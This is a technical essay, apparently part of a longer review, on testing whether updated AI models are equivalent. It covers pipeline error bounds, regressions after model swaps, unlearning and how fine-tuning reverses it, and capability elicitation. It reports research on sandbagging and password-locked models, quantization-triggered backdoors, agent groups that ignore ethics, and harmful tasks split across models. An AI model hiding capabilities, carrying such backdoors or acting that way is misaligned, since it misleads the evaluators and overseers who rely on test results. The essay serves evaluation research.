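With a random oracle, a server that keeps only a short summary of a long file almost always fails. If the hashes and challenges are 128 bits long and the server makes a trillion queries, its chance of success is below one in 10²⁶, according to the bound given by Ristenpart and colleagues. But many practical hash functions first compress the file M into a short string Y and then combine Y with the challenge C. With such a function, the server can compute Y, delete the file and still answer every challenge correctly.

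The security proof for the random oracle, the indifferentiability proof and the proof of the composition theorem are all correct, but the theorem covers only attacks by a single adversary that keeps all its memory throughout. The storage check has two stages, and the cheating server carries only a short string from the first to the second. The simulator in the theorem's proof needs its own memory to keep its answers consistent, and it can't carry that memory between the stages. Ristenpart and colleagues believe nobody had noticed this condition before. The full version of their paper discusses how the same limitation affects universal composability.

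In this case the designer can avoid the attack by hashing the challenge before the file. SafeStore, the storage system that inspired the example, already did this. Ristenpart and colleagues also propose a stronger property, reset indifferentiability, in which the distinguisher may erase the simulator's memory at any time. This property carries over to games with several stages, but they prove that a broad class of efficient hash functions, including those that read their input once from start to finish, can't have it.

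### How differences accumulate over many calls

For language models, we can at least calculate how far a difference between single replies can grow when a pipeline calls the model repeatedly. A call's history is everything that happened before it, including earlier replies and tool results. We assume that the total variation distance between the two models' next replies is at most ε at every history the pipeline can reach, and that the rest of the pipeline works the same way with either model.

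1. Two distributions at a distance of at most ε overlap by at least 1 − ε. We can therefore draw one reply from each model in such a way that the two replies are identical with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. We run both pipelines side by side and give the surrounding software the same random numbers in each. As long as their histories are identical, the next replies are identical with probability at least 1 − ε.
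3. All k replies are identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, in which case both pipelines produce the same result.
4. A distinguisher can benefit only from runs that differ, so its advantage is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, the bound is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Calls | Bound for ε = 0.01 | Bound for ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
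| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 9.5% |

Some pairs of models reach the bound. Suppose version 1.1 is the same as version 1.0 except that a random 1% of its replies have an added word that version 1.0 never uses. A distinguisher who looks for the word in 100 replies has an advantage of 63%. If the pipeline deletes the word before anyone sees it, the advantage is 0.

The same calculation applies within a single reply, because a model picks each token after reading the ones before it. If two versions differ by 1% at every token, replies of 100 tokens can differ by up to 63%. For long replies, ε may therefore be close to 1, which would make the bound of little use. The bound is more useful when each stage passes on something short, such as a yes or a no. Testers then have to compare only those short outputs.

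### Why an average over test prompts isn't enough

The bound requires the models to be close at every reachable history. An average over test prompts doesn't establish this, because a pipeline generates its own prompts, which may differ from the test prompts. Suppose two versions give the same replies to all the test prompts, none of which contains an error message longer than a page, but version 1.1 misreads such messages. A coding pipeline produces one when a program crashes and puts it into the next prompt. The difference at this history may be 1, even though the measured difference was 0.

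Early replies also affect later prompts. If version 1.1 splits a task into smaller pieces than version 1.0 does, every later call contains a different question. A small difference at the start can produce inputs that neither version received in testing.

Testers can use an average distance between the two models if they take it over histories from the old model's runs in the pipeline. They save the history before each call and compare both models' next replies to it. If the average distance is d, complete runs of k calls differ by at most kd, because the first disagreement between the two runs must come at a history that the old model produced. An average distance of 0.0001 over 100 calls therefore limits the difference to 1%. This result holds only for that pipeline and the tasks it was given, and testers need enough samples to estimate small distances.

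### When checks and votes reduce a difference

Many systems discard or correct some of the replies they receive, which can make two models more alike in use than they are alone. Suppose version 1.0 answers a certain question correctly 90% of the time and version 1.1 does so 80% of the time:

| System | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
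| Up to five attempts, with a perfect check | 99.999% | 99.97% | 0.03 points |
| Majority of 11 independent answers | 99.97% | 98.8% | 1.1 points |

Voting can also magnify a difference. If one version is right 55% of the time and the other 45%, a majority vote over 11 answers is right 63% of the time for the first and 37% for the second, so the gap grows from 10 points to about 27. These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting doesn't correct a mistake that all 11 make.

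A later stage also cannot easily repair an error if an earlier one discarded the information it needs. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compared single calls with pipelines in which the same model solved mathematics problems in stages. The pipelines were up to 40.5 percentage points less accurate. With four stages, the loss was statistically clear for 17 of 20 models on one set of problems and 16 of 20 on another. Where the loss exceeded 5 points, repeating the original problem to a later stage recovered a median of 63% of the lost accuracy. Rewriting the instruction for one stage changed the loss for Gemma 3 12B from 4.5 to 36.5 points. A model's score on complete problems is therefore a poor predictor of its score in a pipeline unless the tester also knows the instructions.

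*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured the effect of checks across 260 configurations with matched computing budgets. Agents are models that carry out tasks over several steps, usually with tools. The system multiplied errors by 17.2 when agents worked independently, and by 4.4 when a central agent validated their work before combining it. These figures compare ways of organising agents, so they don't show how much a check reduces the difference between two versions of a model.

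### Regressions after a model swap

Developers often update a product by changing only the name of the model it calls. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested this practice on models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. The researchers kept the prompt the same and counted a regression when the old model was right and the new one was wrong.

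Replacing Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3.0 gave a regression rate of 22.6%. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 gave 6.7% with one prompt, while going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. Another prompt produced much higher regression rates for nearly all the model families, so the rate depended on the surrounding pipeline as well as on the models.

Regressions occurred even when the new model had a better overall score. Suppose the old model judges 600 of 1,000 documents correctly. If the new model gets 22.6% of those wrong (about 136) but gets 200 others right, its score rises to 664. A customer who depends on the 136 documents is still worse off. A reviewer should also run the old model twice, because some of its judgements may change between runs even without an update.

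It is hard to predict which questions a model will start getting wrong after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied six updates on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to answers worked better. No single signal worked everywhere, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

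A swap can help in one system and hurt in another. *MEME* (2026) tested six memory systems, which store information from earlier sessions and retrieve it for a model that answers questions. The researchers replaced the answering model, GPT-4.1 mini, with Claude Sonnet 4 and kept the model inside the memory system the same. They ran 100 episodes:

| Memory system | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
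|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 25% | 20% |
| text-embedding-3-small (search by meaning) | 33% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 25% |
| Graphiti | 3% | 3% |
| MD-flat | 42% | 46% |
| Karpathy Wiki | 10% | 10% |

The models have the same overall score in two systems, but both scores are so low that the memory system may have failed to supply the information either model needed, so the match doesn't show that the models are equivalent there. Overall scores also hide larger changes, such as a fall in accuracy from 96% to 43% on one type of task with search by meaning.

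In all of these swaps, the model and the rest of the system still exchanged text. Agents in some experimental groups instead pass each other their internal numerical states. *LatBridge* (2026) found that replacing a model in such a group requires matching the new model's internal representations to those the other agents can use. Two models could therefore give identical replies to every prompt without being interchangeable in such a group.

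### Taking over another model's work

An update can also happen in the middle of a task, so that the new model continues from a history that the old one wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared conversations without a switch to conversations that one model began and another finished. The score changed significantly at the 95% level for 16 of 72 switches on a test of answering questions about a text, and for 18 of 72 on a test of following instructions over several turns. Chance alone would produce about four on each test.

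Switching models lowered some scores and raised others. In the question-answering test, DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 0.04 lower after taking over from GPT-5 nano, and GPT-5 nano scored about 0.04 higher after taking over from a Gemini 3 model. A good start by one model may help a weaker model finish.

*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that work over a series of sessions. Qwen3.5-27B and a DeepSeek model both did worse when they took over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B than when they continued from their own history. The small model did better when it took over from either of the larger ones. The direction of both effects was the same whether the swap came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Once the system had replaced the inherited history with a summary, most measures of behaviour moved back towards what the new model did on its own.

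These results show why the pipeline bound has to cover histories that either model could write. A tester who runs each version from the beginning never sees the new version continue the old one's work. Stored memory creates the same problem over a longer period. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old memory store, fully rebuilding the search index, and keeping the source records where policy permits.

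### Combining models

The larger system may also include models from other developers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that testing each model separately can underestimate the risk of misuse. A user can split a harmful task between two models. A capable, well-behaved model handles the difficult parts that look harmless, and a weaker model with fewer restrictions handles the easy parts that the first would refuse. In their experiments, combinations of models succeeded much more often than either model alone.

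The relation "no worse than" can also fail to hold inside a larger system. Suppose version 1.1 refuses exactly the same requests as version 1.0 but solves more of the difficult, harmless-looking problems. It may pass every test for harmful replies and still be more dangerous than version 1.0 when combined with another model. To detect this, testers need contexts that include that other model.

### Single agents and groups of agents

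The most direct evidence that equivalence can fail in a larger system comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with groups that used the same model. The 12 tasks set a business goal against ethical behaviour. In ten, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, in scenarios based on real enforcement actions by US agencies. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

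Another language model scored the consultancy proposals against guidelines adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The researchers scored the software tasks directly, using the share of recommended articles that were misinformation and the share of sepsis cases the system missed. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. They ran each consultancy scenario 15 times and each software task 50 times.

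With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. The ethics gap arose partly because single agents refused more often and received high ethics scores for refusing. But leaving out refusals reduced the gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the consultancy grader's original scale of 1 to 7. Human raters also scored single agents higher in a sample of 74 proposals, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for groups.

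Judging from the transcripts, the gap seemed to have two causes. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and agents working on financial projections or web searches tended to ignore the ethics of the whole proposal. Agents who did raise concerns often got no answer, and others then left them out of later emails. In tests of 90 organisations with 3 to 16 agents, the gap didn't depend strongly on how the group was organised.

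Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which makes this a controlled swap of one version for its successor. Their regression results give the change in ethics score from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, both for single agents and for groups:

| Task | Change for single agents | Change for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.07 | +0.50 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.02 | +0.17 |
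| News recommendation | +0.21 | +0.21 |

On the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the change for single agents was too small to be statistically significant. A tester who used only single agents and allowed a difference of 0.1 in average scores would have called the two versions equivalent on both tasks, although their scores differed widely in groups. On the news task, single agents and groups changed by the same amount, so the single-agent comparison happened to give the right answer.

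Here the newer version was better, and updating to it did no harm. But a company that went back to Opus 4.1 after finding little difference between single agents could have made its groups of agents much less ethical.

The change for single agents may have been small partly because their scores were already high, leaving little room for improvement. In the sample that people rated, the automatic grader gave single agents using Opus 4.1 an average of 0.85 out of 1. A finer scale might have shown a difference between the versions even when agents were tested alone. The gap between single agents and groups was similarly large for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap. All these models date from 2025, so the sizes of the differences may not apply to current ones.

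Other experiments have compared single agents with groups of agents but have not looked at version changes. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a preregistered study, concluded that developers of agents that serve users should have to show that a group is worth using. This helps a developer choose a design, but a reviewer with an existing group still has to find out what happens when its model changes.

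Shen and colleagues replaced every agent in a group at once. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test in which only one agent gets the new version, although companies that update their products at different times will create such mixtures. It also appears that nobody has taken two versions matched on prompts, within a stated tolerance, and measured how much they differ in groups of different sizes. For combinations like those in Jones and colleagues' work, the missing experiment would keep the weaker model and the tasks fixed and change only the version of the stronger model.

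## Models with matching outputs that respond differently to fine-tuning

Two models that behave alike in every pipeline may still behave differently once a customer trains both on the same data, because fine-tuning changes their weights. The clearest evidence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove a skill or an area of knowledge from a trained model. Lasting removal matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them.

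### Matching a model that never learned Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested unlearning under ideal conditions. They treated Korean as the unwanted skill and English as the one to keep, and compared three models with the same architecture and 100 million parameters each:

| Model | Starting point | Training | Relearns Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
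| Oracle | Random weights | A billion tokens of English | Slowly |
| Matched model | A model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean | The oracle's outputs | Quickly |
| Fresh student | Random weights | The oracle's outputs | Slowly |

(Lee and colleagues call the bilingual starting model the "reference model", but it has nothing to do with the reference model of an approval regime.)

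The researchers trained the other two models to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on English and Korean text. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 only when two distributions are identical. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.0002, for example, limits the distance to 0.01. The divergence fell towards zero for both models. A tester who prompted the three models with similar text would have found them almost equivalent.

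Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and checked the models every five steps. The matched model quickly got better at predicting Korean text, while the oracle and the fresh student improved much more slowly, both at about the same speed. This held at every learning rate.

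The researchers repeated the experiment with arithmetic, using models of 300 million parameters. They kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division. The original model had solved 87% of the multiplication and division problems. After matching, its outputs were close to those of an oracle that had never trained on these problems. As before, though, it relearned them much faster than the oracle or the fresh student.

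The matched model and the fresh student had the same teacher, training text and settings, and differed only in their starting weights. The matched model's head start must therefore come from something its earlier training left in those weights, though the experiment doesn't show where. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training text, far more than any hazardous topic would in practice.

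### Unlearning without an oracle

Developers don't normally have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues also tested ordinary unlearning methods. One trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens whenever it reads Korean. This raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 3.47 to 12.38. A perfectly even spread over the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give about 12.45. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Anyone prompting the model would have thought its Korean was gone, but fine-tuning quickly brought it back.

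The researchers then distilled the unlearned model by training a randomly initialised student on its outputs. The student relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. Distillation worked less well when the teacher still showed some of the unwanted skill. In arithmetic, for example, a teacher treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted material, could still solve 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. A teacher treated with the method that evens out predictions could solve only 1.3%, and its students resisted relearning better.

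Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues tried adding noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. More noise made relearning slower, but the repair took more compute. The repair was incomplete on Gemma 2 2B, a published model with about two billion parameters. Light noise reduced its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 55% to 49%, and the heaviest noise reduced it to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The researchers attribute the incomplete repair to a lack of data, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model.

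### Equal functions with different gradients

Many different settings of a model's weights can produce the same outputs on the inputs tried. Each training step adjusts the weights using the gradient, which measures how quickly and in which direction the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. Two models with identical outputs can have different gradients.

Models with only two parameters can have matching outputs and still respond differently to fine-tuning. Suppose a model with parameters u and v takes a number x and returns u × v × x. Model A has u = 0 and v = 1, and model B has u = 0 and v = 0.1. Both return 0 for every x, so no prompt or scaffold can distinguish them.

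Now we fine-tune both to return x itself, using the loss ½(uv − 1)².

1. The gradient is (uv − 1)v for the parameter u and (uv − 1)u for the parameter v.
2. At the start, this gives −1 and 0 for model A, and −0.1 and 0 for model B.
3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each parameter moves by 0.1 times its gradient in the opposite direction. In model A, u rises to 0.1. In model B, it rises to 0.01.
4. Model A now returns 0.1 × 1 × x = 0.1x, and model B returns 0.01 × 0.1 × x = 0.001x.

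After one step, A's output is already 100 times B's. Further steps give these results:

| Training steps | Model A returns | Model B returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.51x | 0.007x |
| 15 | 0.92x | 0.04x |
| 42 | 1.00x | 0.91x |
| 100 | 1.00x | 1.00x |

Model A resembles the matched model. A model with u = 0.79 and v = 1.27 returns roughly x, and training it in very small steps to return 0 brings it close to model A. This unlearning sets u to 0 but leaves v large, so relearning only has to restore u. In model B, both parameters are small, so both have to grow during relearning.

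*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of this model with matrices in place of u and v. In its simplified setting, a feature that is zero after pretraining (the first stage of training) stays zero throughout fine-tuning. In our example, u and v likewise stay at 0 if both start there, because both gradients are then 0.

### Differences that nobody tried to hide

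Fine-tuning can also reverse which of two ordinary models performs better. Springer and colleagues compared published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on the same instruction-following data, the longer-trained checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% worse on the ARC science questions. A reviewer who only prompted the released checkpoints would not have found this disadvantage.

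Springer and colleagues attribute the reversal to models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. When they added noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the longer-trained ones lost more of their ability to predict text. These experiments also removed a possible confound in the OLMo comparison, whose checkpoints came from different points in a schedule of falling learning rates. They found no reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so the effect may depend on size or appear only later in larger models.

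An older experiment comes closer to holding the outputs equal. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on artificial text from a known grammar, for which the lowest possible loss was 3.196. They trained one model normally and another, with the same architecture, to do badly on later tasks without changing its loss on the text. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206. By the √(KL/2) bound, each model's predictions were on average within about 0.07 of the true probabilities, so the two models' predictions were on average within about 0.13 of each other.

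The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations. On one task, the classifier was 89.9% accurate with the normal model and 83.1% accurate with the other. On a harder task, accuracy was 49.2% and 42.3%. A classifier that received only the true probabilities, as if from a perfect lookup table, did worse than both, at 71.2% and 39.7% on the two tasks. A model's usefulness for further training therefore depends on more than the quality of its predictions.

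Liu and colleagues also found that training beyond the point where the loss stopped falling made models better at later tasks, the opposite of the OLMo result. Springer and colleagues say the two results don't conflict, because models trained on web text rarely reach that point. Either way, the score before fine-tuning poorly predicts which model will adapt better.

The difference can also be deliberate. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) showed in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that a model can pass its tests as released but misbehave after ordinary compression, so testing needs to include the compressed version that users will run.

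### Leaving the material out of training

If unlearning leaves traces in the weights, developers can try to keep the material out of the training data instead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents that might contain hazardous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They compared these with models trained on unfiltered data and then given circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

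The two safeguards worked about equally well in response to prompts. Circuit breaking was slightly better at lowering scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and filtering was slightly better when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Neither damaged the models' general knowledge much.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. A company that fine-tuned the circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

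When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it, but the circuit-broken models mostly could not. Filtering is therefore a stronger safeguard than circuit breaking when users can retrain the model, but a weaker one when a search tool can supply the missing information. No safeguard in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

### Results from 2026

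Later, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured resistance to fine-tuning in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached this level fastest.

The experiment compared four treatments: removing medical documents, removing individual medical tokens, removing documents and then applying RMU, and removing documents while adding suppression. Suppression interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives the number of tokens required, in millions.

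| Parameters | Documents removed | Tokens removed | Documents removed, then RMU | Documents removed, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest models, suppression required about 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone, and about 14 times as much as filtering followed by RMU. Scores before fine-tuning did not reflect this difference. The RMU model's loss on medical questions was 4.69 above the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than the suppressed model's 4.09, although the RMU model needed far less retraining.

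*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a larger advantage for removing tokens. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to recover as a model treated with RMU, and a model trained with the unwanted tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The RMU model in Glarou and Jaggi's table withstands more fine-tuning than the model trained on filtered documents because they applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data.

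Filtering also looks much weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's results than in O'Brien and colleagues'. A filtered model with a billion parameters caught up after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, about 0.0005% of the text used in its pretraining. Even with suppression, the share was only about 0.01%. The two studies covered different subjects and used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which depends partly on their style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. A model probably picks up the style of a field sooner than its facts. A claim that a model is resistant to fine-tuning is therefore unclear unless it specifies which behaviour counts as recovery.

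### Why a fine-tuning context needs a budget

If a class of contexts allows unlimited fine-tuning and testers record only the models' final behaviour, almost any two models of the same design can end up alike, because they learn the behaviour from the training data. With enough Korean text, the oracle would learn Korean too, and in the two-parameter example, both models return x after 100 steps. Asking whether some amount of fine-tuning could make a model harmful has the same problem, since the answer is nearly always yes for a sufficiently capable model.

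A more useful observation is the cost of reaching a stated behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is returning at least 0.9x. Model A gets there in 15 steps and model B in 42, so the result of a test depends on the limit:

- With a limit of 10 steps, neither model succeeds.
- With a limit of 30 steps, only A succeeds.
- With a limit of 50 steps, both succeed.

The class of all runs of up to 50 steps still distinguishes the models, because it includes runs that stop at 30. A tester who looks only at step 50 would miss the difference. Checking the models throughout the run, as Lee and colleagues did every five steps, avoids this.

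The amount of fine-tuning needed to produce a given harmful behaviour also suits a "no worse than" comparison. A reviewer could require that a new version need at least 90% as much as the reference model. If the reference model needed 2.09 million tokens, a version that needed 0.15 million would fail, even if both refused every harmful prompt before fine-tuning.

The budget should specify both the content and the amount of the training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that don't include it. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), fine-tuning on 400 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised the success rate of attacks on an unlearned model to about 40%. These runs are especially informative because the data didn't teach the behaviour, so most of it must already have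 been in the weights.

Any measured cost is an upper limit on the true one, since a more skilful trainer might need less. In Lee and colleagues' tests on hazardous knowledge, for instance, one rival unlearning method held up against several ways of fine-tuning but was much weaker against another. A tester who had left out that one would have overestimated the cost. This is a reason to try several datasets and learning rates on each version and compare the cheapest successes. (Researchers also use fine-tuning to predict what prompts could bring out, which is a different purpose.)

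A determined user could spend far more than these experiments cost. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if each processor rents for $3 an hour. Their result is strong evidence against accidental recovery during a customer's routine fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence against recovery by someone willing to spend $10,000.

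## Fine-tuning as a conservative test of what prompts could bring out

Testers can't try every prompt, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit on what prompts might bring out. Fine-tuning could supply an upper limit. If a short training run can make a model do anything the best prompt could, testers can train the model, measure how well it does, and conclude that no prompt will do better. They would then be using a few contexts from a stronger class to set a limit for a weaker class that they can't search in full.

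### Sixty-five models that had unlearned biology

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompt attacks on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge and saved eight copies of the model at different points in each training run. Including one published model, they had 65 models in total. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on which guessing scores 25%.

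They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five used a prompt that had to work for any question. The other six tampered with the model itself: two altered its internal states, one removed the least important weights, and three fine-tuned it. For each unlearning method, the table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the copy that best combined forgetting with general ability.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
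|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 models against a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. These counts are weaker evidence than they would be for 65 independent models, because all the models come from one base model and most are successive copies from the same eight training runs.

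Fine-tuning also took little data and compute. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps or fewer, on at most 128 examples, undid every method that left the model useful. Their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps, so that limit doesn't cover every attack in the study. A single step on 64 texts raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The texts were biology papers without hazardous content, so the step can hardly have taught the model the answers. TAR, which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning, resisted it much better, but the resulting model was barely fluent, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

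Across the 65 models, the success rates of the prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, and generally less strongly with those of the tampering attacks. Among the kinds of tampering, the best predictors of prompt attacks were milder ones, such as removing weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. These therefore give testers a better estimate of what prompt attacks could do than heavy fine-tuning, which gives an upper limit. When Che and colleagues predicted the worst prompt attack on a model from three other attacks, the best set of prompt attacks explained 77% of the variation, and the best set that included tampering explained 82%. Tampering didn't help to predict the average prompt attack.

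Che and colleagues use the word "conservative" in three different ways. Their abstract calls tampering a conservative estimate of how well prompt attacks succeed, meaning that it tends to overstate the model's vulnerability. Their list of contributions says that fine-tuning attacks can "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness", which is the reverse of what they found. In an appendix, they use the word for a figure that probably understates how useful tampering is for prediction.

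### Where the ceiling gave way

In the table, a prompt attack exceeded the ceiling only on the original model, where it reached 75% and tampering reached 71%. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine models, measuring how often each complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the prompt attacks on the eight models trained to refuse, but not on the ninth, which its makers had trained to comply with everything. Neither the original model nor the ninth had a safeguard to undo, so fine-tuning may be good at removing suppression without being especially good at improving what a model already does openly.

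A ceiling measured with single prompts also doesn't cover longer conversations. Tampering followed by a single prompt did not generally beat Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs, although the two tended to succeed on the same models. The ceiling may not carry over to another test of the same subject either, because success at recovering WMDP-Bio answers was mostly a poor predictor of scores on a different biology test from the UK institute.

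### Models with a known hidden skill

In Che and colleagues' experiments, nobody knew what the best possible prompt could achieve. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training each model to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows how much a prompt can bring out, and testers without the password can measure how much of that performance fine-tuning recovers.

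For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each multiple-choice answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered skill in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Ordinary prompts brought out only the weaker model's performance, as Greenblatt and colleagues intended. On MMLU, including a correctly answered example in the prompt sometimes failed to bring out better performance too. But Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning brings out more than a skilled prompt writer could.

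Most of these locks came from fine-tuning, which may change a model only shallowly. To check this, the researchers trained tiny models with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but that was still not much data.

Later work supports the main result for locks of this kind. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on demonstrations as the most widely adopted way to recover hidden skills. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) matched fine-tuning without changing any weights, by moving a model's internal state along one direction that they could find from two to five pairs of examples. Across 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94%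 to 101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance.

Their explanation is that the lock keeps accuracy low until the internal state passes a threshold, so a tester who pushes the state only part of the way may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the skill is absent. The direction also differed depending on whether the model underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's own successful attempts). Testers wouldn't know in advance which direction to use with a model that underperforms for an unknown reason.

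### When a prompt reaches further than training

A class of test contexts that allows fine-tuning can also include every prompt, but testers would still have to search those prompts. They need a few low-compute fine-tuning runs, each followed by a plain question, to work at least as well as the best prompt anyone could write.

That is false for prompts that supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, resisted fine-tuning but could use an answer supplied in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude such prompts by definition. They say a model possesses a skill only if a "reasonable" prompt brings it out, and they don't count a request to translate French that comes with a French dictionary. This definition is sensible, but an attacker can attach the dictionary, so testers have to examine documents and search tools separately.

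Fine-tuning on poor data can also miss abilities that a prompt could bring out. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but fell short of their own scores with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, even training on the reference answers left a large gap, which closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had learned from. Testers of a new model have no such source of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 used demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which makes a low score less reassuring.

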